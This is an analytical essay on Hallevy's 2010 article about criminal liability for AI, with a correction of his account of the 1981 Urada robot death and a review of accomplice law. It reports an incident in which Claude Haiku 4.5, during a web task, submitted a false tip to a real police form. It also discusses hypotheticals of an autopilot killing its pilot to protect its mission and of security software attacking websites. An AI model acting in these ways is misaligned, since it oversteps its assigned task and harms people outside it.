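# Gabriel Hallevy's 2010 article on the criminal liability of artificial intelligence entities

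## The article, its definitions and the 1981 factory death it opens with

*The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010) is an article by Gabriel Hallevy, a professor of criminal law at Ono Academic College in Israel. It examines who is criminally liable when an artificial intelligence system does something that would be a crime if a person did it. Hallevy offers three models of liability. Two place liability on the programmer or user, and the third treats the machine itself as an offender.

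The article appeared in volume 4, issue 2 of the Akron Intellectual Property Journal (2010), a law journal of the University of Akron in Ohio. It was the first article in the issue, and the others covered data breaches, blogging, Canadian patents and spam. The lawyer Müslüm Fincan translated it into Turkish, with Hallevy's consent, as *Yapay Zekaya Sahip Varlıkların Cezai Sorumluluğu* (2018).

Hallevy argues that as long as people used computers only as tools, a computer differed little from a screwdriver, a car or a telephone. In his view, the trouble began when machines moved from "thinking" in a figurative sense to actually thinking. He first examines the three laws of robotics from the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), which require a robot not to harm people, to obey them and to protect itself, in that order of priority. Hallevy finds that the laws contradict one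 another, for example when a police robot is ordered to arrest a suspect who resists, or when a surgical robot's patient refuses an operation that the doctor insists on.

Society already uses criminal law to deal with such conflicts between people, and Hallevy proposes extending it to AI. He cites corporations as a precedent: people once feared that companies could commit crimes with impunity, but the fear eased considerably because companies were subject to criminal and corporate law. He therefore asks whether the growing intelligence of "AI entities", his term for AI systems with or without a robot body, brings them under the same legal control as other legal entities.

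### Actus reus and mens rea

Criminal lawyers divide an offence into two elements. The actus reus, or external element, is an act or omission, together with any result or circumstances that the offence requires. For murder, the result is someone's death. The mens rea, or mental element, has several levels. Hallevy puts knowledge at the top, sometimes with a further requirement of intent or specific intent, by which he means aiming for a particular event to happen. He places negligence, which is being unaware of a risk that a reasonable person would have been aware of, at the lower end, along with strict liability offences.

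A spider and a parrot illustrate the division. The spider can act but has no capacity for a mental element, so its bite is not a crime. The parrot can repeat an insult it has heard but does not mean the words, so it cannot meet the mental element of defamation.

Hallevy then adds the premise that criminal liability requires only these two elements, whether the candidate is a human being, a corporation or an AI entity. Much of the article depends on this premise. Any further capacities an entity has make no difference, so the test does not separately require a sense of right and wrong or the ability to suffer under a punishment. A reader who thinks blame requires something of that kind will disagree with Hallevy here, before any of his three models comes up.

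### Five attributes of an AI entity

For his definition Hallevy borrows five attributes from *What is AI, Anyway?*, a 1987 article by the AI researcher Roger Schank. These are the things one expects of an intelligent entity:

- Communication. The easier it is to communicate with an entity, the more intelligent it seems. One can communicate with a dog, though not about Einstein's theory of relativity. One can discuss the theory with a small child, in terms that a child can grasp.
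- Internal knowledge. The entity knows something about itself.
- External knowledge. It knows about the outside world, learns about it and uses what it has learned.
- Goal-driven behaviour. It acts in order to reach its goals.
- Creativity. When one course of action fails, it can try another.

Hallevy illustrates the last attribute by comparing a fly with an artificially intelligent robot. A fly trying to leave a room will keep hitting the window pane, while the robot will try the door after bumping into the window. Hallevy writes that most AI entities have all five attributes by definition.

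These five criteria are easy to meet. A robot vacuum cleaner that backs away from a chair leg and takes another line across the carpet counts as creative, even though it makes nothing new. Only "some" self-knowledge is required, and communication is a matter of degree. None of the five requires consciousness, feelings or moral understanding. The definition's breadth is useful because it covers ordinary machines of 2010 as well as imagined ones. But a system can meet all five criteria while it remains unclear whether it knows or intends anything in the sense that an offence requires.

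As an example of a system with abilities beyond the five, Hallevy cites Blue Matter, an algorithm that researchers from IBM and elsewhere announced at a conference in 2009 and that supposedly had the thinking abilities of a cat. His sources are a web article headlined "'Thinking' Supercomputer Now Conscious as a Cat" and an IBM research report whose title describes Blue Matter as a framework for molecular simulation. These sources are weak evidence that the algorithm could think, and the article's opening story has a similar problem.

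### The death of Kenji Urada

Hallevy opens with the death of a 37-year-old worker at a Japanese motorcycle factory in 1981. In his account, a robot with artificial intelligence wrongly identified the man as a threat to its mission and calculated that the most efficient way to remove the threat was to push him into a neighbouring machine. It did so with its hydraulic arm, killing him instantly, and went back to work. Hallevy says this is not science fiction and asks who will answer for the cold-blooded and premeditated killing. Shortly afterwards he cites the incident as proof that AI entities are already dangerous.

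Hallevy's three footnotes for the story all cite *Toward the Human-Robot Co-Existence Society* (2009) by Yueh-Hsuan Weng, Chien-Hsun Chen and Chuen-Tsai Sun, and one is attached to the sentence about the robot's calculation. But Weng, Chen and Sun give a short and quite different account on page 273. They write that Kenji Urada entered a restricted zone at a Kawasaki plant and did not fully switch the robot off, and its arm pushed him into other machinery. They mention no threat, mission or calculation. Hallevy omits the restricted zone and the switch, attributes the mistake to the robot instead of Urada, and describes the robot as having a plan.

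An older magazine report, The Economist's *Trust me, I'm a robot* (2006), is even harder to reconcile with the claim that the robot mistook Urada for a threat, because it says the arm was "unable to sense him". In this account, Urada climbed over a safety fence to do maintenance work and, in his haste, failed to switch the robot off properly. The arm kept working and accidentally pushed him into a grinding machine.

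Japanese safety specialists still call the accident the "Urada case". Fujimori (藤森) dates it to July 1981 in *産業用ロボットの特別規制について* ("On the special regulation of industrial robots"), a research report for Japan's health and labour ministry. Urada was inspecting and servicing equipment around the robot after a fault. The robot's arm pressed on his back, and he died of ruptured internal organs. Fujimori classes the case as a common type of accident, in which a worker enters the robot's range to deal with a problem and the robot suddenly resumes normal operation.

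The sources disagree about why the robot was on. Weng and colleagues and The Economist say Urada left it on. Some press reports from the months after the accident, which the authorities made public only in December 1981, said he hit the "on" switch by mistake. *The First Person Ever Killed By A Robot Died 45 Years Ago* (Hale, 2024) likewise says he leapt over a chain fence and reportedly turned the robot on by accident.

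*Safety problems with Industrial Robots and FTA* (Kawaguchi, Sugimoto and colleagues, 1982), a technical note from the Japanese Labour Ministry's safety institute, may explain how both versions arose. It describes a worker who noticed trouble on a shaving machine, which finishes gears and ran in tandem with a robot. He switched off the link and adjusted the machine by hand. When he switched the link back on, the robot's arm, which had been on standby behind him, shot out to its full length and crushed him against the machine. If this was Urada, he had indeed left the robot live, and he had also set it moving himself.

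The identification is uncertain, however, because Kawaguchi and colleagues name neither the man nor the plant. *Robot-Related Fatality Involving a U.S. Manufacturing Plant Employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) summarises four Japanese deaths from an earlier publication. In the first, a repairman climbed a safety fence and ended up against a grinding machine. In the third, a worker reactivated a robot before he was clear of it. Either the same death appears twice in that list, or the man at the shaving machine was someone else.

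The safety literature shows how a robot of that period could kill without identifying anyone. Kawaguchi and colleagues distinguish seven ways in which a robot comes to a stop. In one of them, the robot stays in automatic mode and waits for a condition, such as a signal from a limit switch or a neighbouring machine, then moves without anyone pressing a button. To a worker, a waiting robot looks much like one that has stopped for good. In all three of the casualties they describe, the worker entered the danger area while the robot stood still, and it then started unexpectedly. They end with the hope that robots will come to detect an approaching person and act safely, which a government institute still regarded as work for the future in December 1982.

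The first robot death that Sanderson and colleagues could document in the United States, in July 1984, also involved a robot that did not detect a person in its way. The robot, at a die-casting plant, pinned a worker against a steel pole and kept pressing on his chest because it had not finished its programmed path. Sanderson and colleagues suggested software that would reverse the arm when it met an obstruction, and noted that one American manufacturer had developed such a system.

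An arm that keeps pushing against whatever blocks it behaves like the fly at the window pane, so it lacks the fifth attribute Hallevy requires of an AI entity. Even if the robot that killed Urada met the definition, it would resemble the spider, because it moved and a man died, but nothing in the reports points to a mental element. The three models can be tested just as well on invented cases, but Hallevy's claim that the problem had already arrived depends on the story. Industrial robots were certainly dangerous in 1981, but there is no evidence that one of them had formed a plan to kill.

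The Japanese government responded to the accident with rules for employers. Until then, Fujimori explains, the country's workplace safety ordinance had no provisions specific to industrial robots. A 1982 Labour Ministry survey found six robot accidents in 1981, including Urada's, and in five of them the arm had struck or caught the worker. In 1983 the ministry added four articles to the ordinance, covering programming, operation, inspection and routine checks. Among other things, employers had to keep workers away from running robots with a fence or something similar, and generally had to stop a robot before anyone repaired it. Workers who programmed or inspected robots also needed special training.

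In a warning that cited the 1981 death, the International Labour Organization similarly attributed most robot accidents to human error, Reuters reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Robots May Imperil Safety, Group Warns*. That generalization is too simple. The Labour Ministry later counted ten deaths in nine years, and in six of them the robot had moved unexpectedly, for example by turning left instead of right, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Japan Workers Killed by Industrial Robots*.

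### Dennett's clipping and an earlier death

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett used the Urada case to raise the question of machine guilt before Hallevy did. *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (Dennett, 1996) is about HAL, the computer that kills members of its crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The essay starts from a clipping from the *Philadelphia Inquirer* of 9 December 1981, headlined "Robot killed repairman, Japan reports". Dennett calls the story an anticlimax. At the Kawasaki Heavy Industries plant in Akashi, a malfunctioning arm pushed a repairman against a gearwheel-milling machine after he had failed to follow the instructions for shutting it down.

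Dennett asks why a Philadelphia newspaper reported an industrial accident in Japan when machines kill workers somewhere in the world every day. He answers that the public imagined a robot as a machine that might have a mind and evil intentions, and so might be capable of murder. Sanderson and colleagues had noticed that factory workers also tended to treat robots as more than machines, and the man who died in 1984 had nicknamed his robot "Robby".

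Dennett's essay *When Hal Kills, Who's to Blame?* appeared in a 1997 book on HAL. Dennett treats the murderous robot in the 1981 factory death as something newspaper readers read into the story, while Hallevy reports it as what happened. In an introduction to The MIT Press Reader's *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (2020), the 1997 book's editor, David Stork, wrote that for quite some time the mens rea that matters will be that of a human villain using AI.

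Urada was also not the first person killed by a robot, although both Dennett and The Economist say he was. Guinness World Records' *First human killed by a robot* names Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, who died on 25 January 1979. A one-ton robot that fetched parts from storage was running slowly, so Williams climbed into the rack to get the parts himself, and the robot's arm struck him in the head. Hale writes that the system misidentified him as an object it needed to move, which is quite different from the hostile judgement in Hallevy's story.

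Williams's family brought a civil suit against the manufacturer, arguing that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise. According to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*, the jury took two and a half hours to decide against a division of Litton Industries and ordered it to pay $10 million. Hale adds that the sum rose to $15 million in 1984. Sanderson and colleagues had evidently missed the case when they described the die-casting accident in 1986 as the first publicly documented robot death in the country.

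### How the story spread

Hallevy retold the story in nearly the same words in his 2013 book *When Robots Kill*, and other writers took it from him. In VentureBeat's *Robots can kill, but can they murder?* (2017), Larry Alton restores Urada's name and states as fact that the robot "for some reason" identified him as a threat. Alton later discusses Hallevy's book but does not attribute this detail to it. *Robots Are Already Killing People* (2023), an essay on the website of the security expert Bruce Schneier, does cite the book. In the essay, the robot malfunctions and kills Urada because he is in its path, but in the next sentence it has "simply determined" that pushing him was the best way to eliminate a threat. The essay does not address the discrepancy between these explanations.

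Hale was more cautious. He gave the accidental switch-on first and then quoted Hallevy's version, introducing it with the word "sensationally", but he did not trace it back through its footnotes. In the 2018 Turkish translation, Fincan added notes of his own, one to update a web address and another to mention the film of *I, Robot*, but he left the robot's calculation uncorrected, with its footnote to Weng, Chen and Sun.

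## When the programmer or user answers for the machine

Hallevy's first model, perpetration-via-another, covers people who intend a crime and use an AI entity to commit it. The second, natural-probable-consequence, covers people who did not plan a crime but should have foreseen it.

### Perpetration via another

Under an old rule of criminal law, a person who commits a crime through somebody blameless is the real perpetrator. If a man sends a small child into a shop to take a watch for him, the man is the thief and the child commits no crime. Lawyers call the child an innocent agent. Hallevy's other examples are a mentally incompetent person and a person who lacks a criminal state of mind. Legally, an innocent agent is an instrument, however sophisticated the agent is.

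The Model Penal Code, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute completed in 1962, includes the rule that anyone who uses an innocent instrumentality to commit a crime is guilty of that crime. The textbook section *§ 30.09. Model Penal Code* calls this an accepted principle.

A conviction of this kind combines one party's conduct with another party's mind. The actus reus is what the agent did, and the mens rea is what the person behind the agent knew or intended. Hallevy puts the AI entity in the agent's place, so a court need not attribute any mental state to the machine. He sees two candidates for the person behind it:

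- The programmer. Someone writes software for a robot, places the robot in a factory, and has it set fire to the building at night when nobody is there. The robot lights the fire, but the programmer is the arsonist.
- The user. Someone buys a servant robot that obeys every order from its master, and orders it to attack anyone who enters the house. The user wrote none of the software but is guilty of the assault, just like an owner who sets a dog on a trespasser.

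Hallevy writes that, in this model, an AI entity is legally no different from a screwdriver or an animal. When a burglar forces a window with a screwdriver, the screwdriver's action is treated as the burglar's. Hallevy acknowledges a practical difference, since a screwdriver cannot carry out orders, a dog can carry out simple ones, and an AI entity can carry out complicated ones.

Hallevy's screwdriver comparison raises a doubt about whether the model needs innocent agency at all. He reasons that neither the programmer nor the user performs an act that fits the definition of the offence, so the law must treat the robot's act as theirs. But a man who leaves a petrol bomb on a timer commits arson himself, without any second actor, and someone who uses a robot to commit arson does the same with a more elaborate device. Gless, Silverman and Weigend (2016), in *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to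 Blame?*, reach the same conviction as Hallevy in this more direct way. They write that a programmer who knowingly makes a robot harm someone commits the crime with a tool, whether or not the tool has artificial intelligence.

Hallevy limits the perpetration-via-another model to old AI systems without advanced capabilities and to newer ones whose advanced capabilities the offender does not use. He says the model does not fit when an AI entity decides to commit an offence based on its own accumulated experience, when nobody designed its software to commit that offence, or when it is only a "semi-innocent" agent.

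These limits make sense when the machine's crime surprises its owner, but they are harder to defend when the owner wanted the crime. A user who orders a system to kill a rival and lets it choose the method relies heavily on its advanced capabilities, but still fully intends the death. On Gless and colleagues' account, that user is clearly guilty.

### When nobody ordered the crime

The natural-probable-consequence model applies to programmers and users who are deeply involved in an AI entity's daily work but have no idea that it is about to commit an offence. In one of Hallevy's two examples, an AI autopilot must protect its mission. The human pilot switches it on, sees a storm ahead and tries to return to base. The autopilot treats the attempt as a threat to the mission, much as the robot does in Hallevy's version of the Urada death, and kills the pilot by cutting off the air supply or firing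 the ejection seat.

The other example is security software that protects a computer system from internet threats. A few days after someone activates it, the software determines that the best defence is to enter websites it classifies as dangerous and destroy the software there. This is a computer offence, although the programmer never wanted it.

To hold these programmers liable, Hallevy borrows the natural-and-probable-consequences doctrine from the law of accomplices. The casebook *Accomplice Liability* quotes the rule from *People v. McCoy* (2001), where the California Supreme Court said that a person who aids a crime is guilty of that crime and of any other offence that was its natural and probable consequence. Suppose two people agree on a burglary and one stabs the householder. The other is also guilty of the stabbing if it was a foreseeable result of the burglary.

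The required mental element is negligence, so in Hallevy's version it is enough that programmers or users should have known the offence was a probable result of what they did. He then distinguishes two situations with very different outcomes.

A programmer or user who was careless but had no criminal plan is liable only for an offence of negligence, and only where the legal system has one. The autopilot's programmer, who set no limit on endangering human life, is guilty of negligent homicide if that offence exists, but of nothing more serious. Hallevy does not work through the security software example in the same way, but under his rule its programmer would probably not be criminally liable in many places. In the United States, for example, the main hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires intentional or knowing conduct.

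If the programmer or user did plan a crime and the AI entity committed a different or additional one, the liability is much heavier. In Hallevy's example, a programmer has an AI entity rob a bank without programming it to kill anyone, and it kills a person who resists. Hallevy considers negligence too mild a charge for such a dangerous enterprise. He would convict the programmer of both the robbery and the killing, as if the programmer had killed knowingly and willingly.

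### Whose crime an accomplice would share

An accomplice normally shares in a crime that someone else committed. In the burglary above, the person with the knife is guilty of the stabbing, and the doctrine extends that guilt to the partner. If the killer is a robot that cannot be guilty, there is no murderer whose crime the programmer could share. For this reason, the textbook section *§ 30.09 Model Penal Code* says that the Code's rules for accomplices do not apply to a person who uses an innocent instrumentality.

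For Hallevy, the AI entity's own liability depends on whether it was an innocent agent. If it was, it is not liable, and its conduct is no different from conduct under the perpetration-via-another model. If it was more than an innocent agent, it is criminally liable along with the programmer or user.

This works for the autopilot, but only because that case does not need the doctrine. Negligent homicide is the programmer's own crime, and a prosecutor could charge it the same way if a badly designed lift had killed the pilot. The doctrine also does not fit the case, because it extends liability from a crime the defendant meant to take part in, and the programmer intended no crime.

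The answer is much weaker for the bank robbery. If the robot is treated as an innocent agent, the perpetration-via-another model applies again, and it takes the mental element from the programmer. The programmer intended a robbery but no death, so that model supports a conviction for robbery and for whatever form of homicide matches the programmer's own state of mind. Convicting the programmer of murder as an accomplice would require the robot to be a murderer. The natural-probable-consequence model, in its harshest application, therefore depends on the direct liability model, the most disputed of the three.

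American prosecutors can also reach the same result through the felony-murder rule. Under that rule, a killing during certain dangerous felonies, usually including robbery, can be murder even if nobody intended it. If a programmer used a robot to rob a bank and the robot killed someone, the rule could well apply without prosecutors needing a theory about accomplices.

### The doctrine's standing in American law

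Hallevy writes that the natural-and-probable-consequences doctrine is widely accepted in accomplice statutes. But in *Wilson-Bey v. United States* (2006), the D.C. Court of Appeals found that only a minority of American jurisdictions followed the doctrine, and the court rejected it for premeditated murder.

That case resembles the bank robbery in one respect. Sckeena Marbury, aged 18, lost a fight with Tomika Blackwell and came back that night with her sister and several friends, who carried knives and bats. Blackwell was stabbed to death. At trial, the prosecutor wanted the jury to be able to convict Marbury of premeditated murder even if she had joined only in an assault, and the judge told the jurors that an accomplice is responsible for the natural and probable consequences of the crime she takes part in. The D.C. Court of Appeals reversed Marbury's murder conviction. It held that the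 prosecution must prove that an accomplice acted with premeditation and intent to kill, as it must for the person who did the stabbing.

The court reasoned that each participant's guilt depends on that participant's own state of mind. It adopted a Maryland judge's example in which a husband finds his wife with a lover and shoots them both. The husband may be guilty only of manslaughter because he was provoked, while the friend who handed him the gun is guilty of murder. By the same logic, a killing by a robot could not determine how guilty its programmer is.

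The Model Penal Code's drafters also opposed the doctrine. In their commentary, they called it "both incongruous and unjust" to convict an accomplice for negligence when convicting the main offender requires more. The D.C. Court of Appeals quotes this passage and cites it to page 312 of the commentary. Hallevy cites page 312 of the Code, but under the title of a companion volume, to support his statement that the doctrine allows liability for negligence where the offence requires a different state of mind. If he meant the same page, he left out the drafters' objection.

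Several of his cases have fared badly too:

- *State v. Carrasco*. Hallevy cites the 1996 ruling of New Mexico's court of appeals, about a man who waited at the wheel while two others attacked a shop clerk. As Stark (1998), in *The Natural and Probable Consequences Doctrine Is Not a Natural Result*, reports, the state's supreme court rejected the doctrine in the same case in 1997.
- *Mitchell v. State* (Nevada, 1998). This decision upheld an accomplice's conviction for attempted murder without proof that he intended to kill. The Nevada Supreme Court abandoned that rule for crimes of specific intent in *Sharma v. State* (2002).
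- *United States v. Greer* (1972). Hallevy cites this federal appeal in support of the programmer's liability for the killing in the bank. According to the D.C. Court of Appeals, the judges in *Greer* rejected foreseeability as a standard for accomplices because it amounted to negligence.
- *State v. Linscott* (Maine, 1987). This one still stood in 2006, when the D.C. court listed it among the minority. It rests on a Maine statute that expressly covers foreseeable crimes.

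New Mexico and Nevada had changed course well before 2010, so these citations were out of date when the article appeared.

Stark thought New Mexico's supreme court was wrong to drop the doctrine, because it makes intent easier to prove against people who help in crimes, and because it applies only to those who have already chosen to commit one. Her second argument gives some support to convicting the bank-robbing programmer, who did choose to commit a crime, but none to using the doctrine against someone who merely carelessly wrote an autopilot.

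California, long the state best known for the doctrine, removed it from murder cases with Senate Bill 1437, signed in 2018. Since January 2019, the state's courts may not attribute malice, the mental element of murder, to people merely because they took part in a crime. The law also limited felony murder mainly to the actual killer, accomplices who intended to kill, and major participants in the felony who showed reckless indifference to human life. *People v. Prettyman* (1996), a California murder case that Hallevy cites for the doctrine, is therefore no longer a guide to murder law there, although the doctrine still applies to other crimes.

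Under the California rule, the robot's legal status matters in the bank example. If the robot is a tool, a prosecutor can argue that the programmer is the actual killer and need not prove reckless indifference. The prosecutor must prove reckless indifference if the robot counts as a separate participant, so treating the robot as an offender would make it harder to convict the programmer of murder.

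### Foreseeing what a learning system will do

Without the accomplice doctrine, most accidents with AI would be treated as ordinary negligence, which is seldom enough for criminal liability. Ferzan (2022) notes that when a statute names no mental element, the Model Penal Code requires at least recklessness, meaning awareness of the risk. Where negligence is enough, as with negligent homicide, a prosecutor must show that the harm was foreseeable, which is difficult when a system changes its behaviour as it learns.

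Gless and colleagues, who compare German and American law, describe two opposite conclusions. The first is that nobody is to blame, because the machine acted on its own in a way nobody could predict. The second is that its makers are to blame for everything, because they knew it was unpredictable. Gless and colleagues reject the first because, in their view, unpredictability creates a duty of care. They compare the case to a zoo manager who lets a tiger out of its cage. The manager cannot plead that tigers are wild animals and beyond anyone's control, since their wildness is the reason to keep the cage shut.

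The comparison is only partly persuasive. Everyone knows what a loose tiger is likely to do, but the makers of a learning system may know only that it will sometimes go wrong, not whether it will break a window or kill someone. Hallevy's test is stricter than the tiger argument on this point, because it requires the particular offence to be a probable consequence. The difficulty is easy to miss in his examples. An autopilot that puts its mission above everything and has no rule against harming people is obviously dangerous. The case would be much harder if the programmer had included such a rule and the system had learned to get around it.

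Gless and colleagues also consider whether the machine's decision breaks the chain of causation, as an arsonist might by burning down the hospital where a road accident victim was recovering. They are reluctant to excuse the maker on that ground, because a self-driving car's apparently free decision may come from faulty programming, and if the car cannot be guilty either, the victim's family would have nobody to hold responsible.

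But they do not want makers to answer for every accident. Self-driving cars could reduce road deaths, but they would disappear from the market if manufacturers could be prosecuted despite taking the greatest care. As a compromise, they would require makers to test a system thoroughly, watch how it learns, follow up customer reports, and take it off the market if they cannot fix a dangerous fault. Makers who did all this would not be negligent, and society would accept the remaining risk. The standard would be stricter for a toy than for a car, because a toy brings less benefit. German product law already imposes many of these duties, including recalls, while American courts have often refused to make manufacturers update products they have sold.

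Duties of this kind resolve much of the objection about foreseeability, because a court can more easily determine whether the company ran the tests and read the complaints than whether an engineer could have imagined a particular death. They still leave a gap when carelessness causes harm that no negligence offence covers, as with the security software.

Legislators could close that gap with endangerment offences, which punish the creation of a risk whether or not anyone comes to harm. The Model Penal Code already has a general one, for recklessly putting another person in danger of death or serious injury. A version for AI might punish the release of a system without adequate safeguards. The crime would be complete on release, so nobody would have to trace the machine's later decisions back to a human mind. But people could face prosecution even if no accident happened, and engineers may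 disagree about which safeguards are adequate. The law professors Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch also favour the human-centred approach. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, they prefer modest changes to the criminal laws that apply to people, possibly with wider civil liability.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

A small incident in 2026 shows how hard it can be to apply either model of liability to a current system. On 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website for unsolved murders, saying it might have information about one of the cases. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), its task was to invent example tasks on random web pages and carry them out. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October. They found it marked as spam in the site's records, and it had never reached an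 investigator.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of unintended behaviour, and describes the real-world impact of the known cases as minimal. Fortune mentions no criminal charge, so applying Hallevy's models to the incident is only an illustration.

The natural offence to consider is making a false report, which under Pennsylvania's statute includes pretending to give the police information about an offence while knowing that one has none. Anthropic was both programmer and user, so Hallevy's two candidates for liability are the same company. A prosecutor would therefore have to find an employee with the necessary mental state or rely on the law of corporate crime.

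Under the perpetration-via-another model, the prosecutor would need to show that someone at Anthropic used Claude to send the police a false tip, and either wanted them to receive it or at least knew that they would. The reported facts suggest otherwise, since the pages were selected at random and the assignment did not mention a murder. Hallevy also excludes this kind of situation from the model, because nobody set the system up to commit the offence.

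The natural-probable-consequence model looks more promising at first. The prosecutor would need to show that a reasonable developer would have expected a false police report as a probable result of the exercise. In the prosecutor's favor, a system that invents tasks on live web pages will eventually come across a form, and a developer could have blocked it from submitting any. But a police tip line is a tiny part of the web, and a developer could foresee that Claude would submit some form without foreseeing that it would submit this one.

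Even a clear finding of carelessness would not lead to a conviction for making a false report, because that offence requires knowledge. Anthropic had planned no other crime, so Hallevy's rule for careless programmers applies, and it allows only an offence of negligence. The Philadelphia police said that technology companies must take all appropriate steps to keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. To punish a company for failing to do so, Pennsylvania would need to make that failure an offence, and its legislators would have to decide whether a tip that ended up in a spam folder was serious enough to be covered.

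## When the machine itself is the offender

The direct liability model applies to an AI entity that does not depend on a particular programmer or user. Hallevy assumes that an offence requires only an actus reus and a mens rea. He argues that a machine can satisfy both, that the exemptions for children and the mentally ill do not cover it, and that courts could adapt ordinary sentences to it. He also compares AI entities with corporations, which can be prosecuted even though they have no body or soul.

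### The capacity for blame

A conviction records that someone caused harm on purpose and also blames them for it. Many criminal lawyers think blame makes sense only for someone who can weigh reasons and act on them. Gless, Silverman and Weigend would hold careless manufacturers liable, but they reject liability for robots on this ground. In their view, today's robots cannot judge their past actions by a moral standard, so a robot could not connect a penalty with its own earlier conduct.

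Abbott and Sarch, in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, reply that legal blame requires less than moral blame. On the theory they adopt, people are legally culpable when their conduct shows too little regard for legally protected interests, whatever they privately feel. They give the example of a company that learns from its employees that its factory is leaking dangerous waste into a town's drinking water, and carries on as before. Similarly, a court could find an AI system culpable if it could take human interests and legal requirements into account but acted as if they hardly mattered.

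This reply improves on Hallevy's premise because it explains what the machine would be to blame for. It also narrows the model considerably. A robot vacuum cleaner may have all five of Hallevy's attributes, but it cannot consider anyone's interests, so it could not disregard them in this sense.

In *Robot Criminals* (2019), Ying Hu would allow criminal liability only for a robot that can make non-trivial moral decisions, can communicate them to people, and may act without immediate human supervision. She defines a moral decision as a choice between actions that ordinary people might consider right or wrong, whether the robot makes it by following strict rules or by weighing competing interests.

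### Acts, knowledge and intent

Hallevy regards the actus reus as the easy part. If an AI entity moves its hydraulic arm and hits a bystander, it has performed the act that assault requires. Omissions are even simpler, because the entity only has to do nothing when it has a duty to act.

The act requirement is harder to meet under American law than it looks. The Model Penal Code requires a voluntary act, which excludes reflexes and convulsions. Abbott and Sarch quote a definition under which only movements guided by conscious mental representations count, and a robot arm may never make such a movement. They suggest that legislators could avoid this problem by giving AI systems a legal duty to avoid certain harms and punishing any breach as an omission. Hallevy assumes such a duty in his remark about omissions.

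Hallevy writes that the real difficulty in most cases is the mental element. He defines knowledge as receiving factual data through the senses and understanding it. Many AI systems have cameras, microphones and touch sensors that send data to a central processor, whose analysis he considers parallel to human understanding. Specific intent, in his view, requires only an aim, which an AI entity can have or be given by a programmer.

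The weak point in Hallevy's definition is the word "understanding". A machine can receive data through sensors without understanding them. The philosopher John Searle made the classic version of this objection in 1980. He imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese well by following rules for matching symbols, but understands no Chinese. Hallevy responds only that advanced algorithms imitate human cognition and that the two processes are not very different, citing an essay by Dennett, among others.

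A court could avoid the question of inner understanding by looking at behaviour, as juries already do with human defendants. Abbott and Sarch sketch tests of this kind:

- Knowledge. A system knows a fact if it has enough of the right dispositions. It confirms the fact when someone asks, acts as if the fact is practically certain, and changes its plans on learning otherwise.
- Intent. Following the philosopher Michael Bratman, they ask whether the system guides its behaviour towards an outcome. A self-driving car intends to hit a pedestrian if it watches for ways to make a collision more likely and adjusts its driving accordingly.

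They test the second idea on a car that hits pedestrians because it aims to reduce the shadows on the street. It has this aim because fewer shadows are correlated with better scores for reliable driving. They suspect this counts as intent, since the car makes collisions more likely as a means to its goal. Hallevy's definition does not distinguish between an outcome a machine pursues as a means and one it only predicts, though a murder case may depend on the difference.

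These tests would let courts use the word "intent" consistently, but passing them does not show that a machine has a mind. A heat-seeking missile would pass the test for intent because it corrects its course whenever its target turns. Nobody would prosecute a missile, so the requirement of insufficient regard for human interests would have to exclude it.

Hallevy makes one exception, for offences that require a feeling such as love, hatred or jealousy. An AI entity cannot commit these, he argues, because such feelings may be beyond the machines of the early twenty-first century. His examples are racist offences and hate crimes. But some hate-crime laws do not require hatred. The Wisconsin statute that the US Supreme Court upheld in 1993 increased the penalty for offenders who intentionally selected a victim because of race, among other characteristics. A machine could select a victim this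 way without feeling anything, on Hallevy's account of intent.

### Exemptions and defences

Young children and people with severe mental illness can escape liability even when they did the act and meant to do it. A six-year-old may push a playmate into a pond intending to hurt him, but no court would convict the child. This casts doubt on the premise that two elements are enough for liability. Abbott and Sarch treat such defences as evidence that the law requires a capacity for blame.

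Hallevy acknowledges the exemptions but argues that the reasons for them do not apply to machines. One reason for exempting children is to protect them from the harm of criminal proceedings and deal with them in other ways, and he asks whether any such alternative exists for AI entities. The older reason is that children do not understand that what they did was wrong. Hallevy replies that most AI algorithms can analyse what is permitted and what is forbidden, citing a 2008 article about a simulator for controlling a wheeled robot. But a robot can stay out of a forbidden area without having any idea why entering it would be wrong.

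His treatment of insanity leaves a larger gap. He argues that a properly working algorithm can analyse the information it receives, so it does not resemble a person who cannot tell right from wrong. He calls it an interesting legal question whether insanity could be a defence for a malfunctioning algorithm, and later suggests that the defence might apply to machines in some form. But when a factory robot kills a worker, its manufacturer will nearly always call that a malfunction. If malfunction were an excuse, the direct liability model would rarely lead to a conviction.

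Other defences apply to machines more easily. Hallevy describes a police robot that is ordered to make an unlawful arrest. If the order is not manifestly unlawful, the robot, like a human officer, is not liable for obeying it. The intoxication defence could be adapted to cover a machine whose operating system is disrupted by a computer virus. The closest human parallel would be a spiked drink, because the machine did not choose to be infected. Someone who planted the virus to cause a crime would be liable under the perpetration-via-another model.

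### Translating the penalties

Hallevy works out how to sentence an AI entity by answering three questions about each of five penalties: what the penalty means for a human, how it affects an AI entity, and what practical measure would have the same meaning for an AI entity.

| Penalty | Meaning for a human | Equivalent for an AI entity |
|---|---|---|
| Death | Loss of life | Deletion of the software that controls it |
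| Prison | Loss of freedom | A fixed period out of use |
| Suspended sentence | The threat of prison after another offence | The same entry in the criminal records |
| Community service | Compulsory work for the community | Compulsory work for the community |
| Fine | Loss of money or other property | Money or property if it has any, otherwise labour |

Hallevy defines an AI entity's life as its existence as an independent entity, and its freedom as the freedom to act in its own field. A surgical robot serving a prison sentence, for example, could not take part in surgery. He claims that each penalty keeps its significance when courts adapt it this way.

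The philosopher Peter Asaro had already questioned whether physically punishing a robot would achieve anything. Robots, unlike companies, have bodies that can be punished. But Asaro points out that physical punishment relies on human fears and desires about pain, freedom of movement and death, and a robot may have none of them. Weng, Chen and Sun quote him in their 2009 article, which is Hallevy's source for the factory death, but Hallevy does not discuss the objection.

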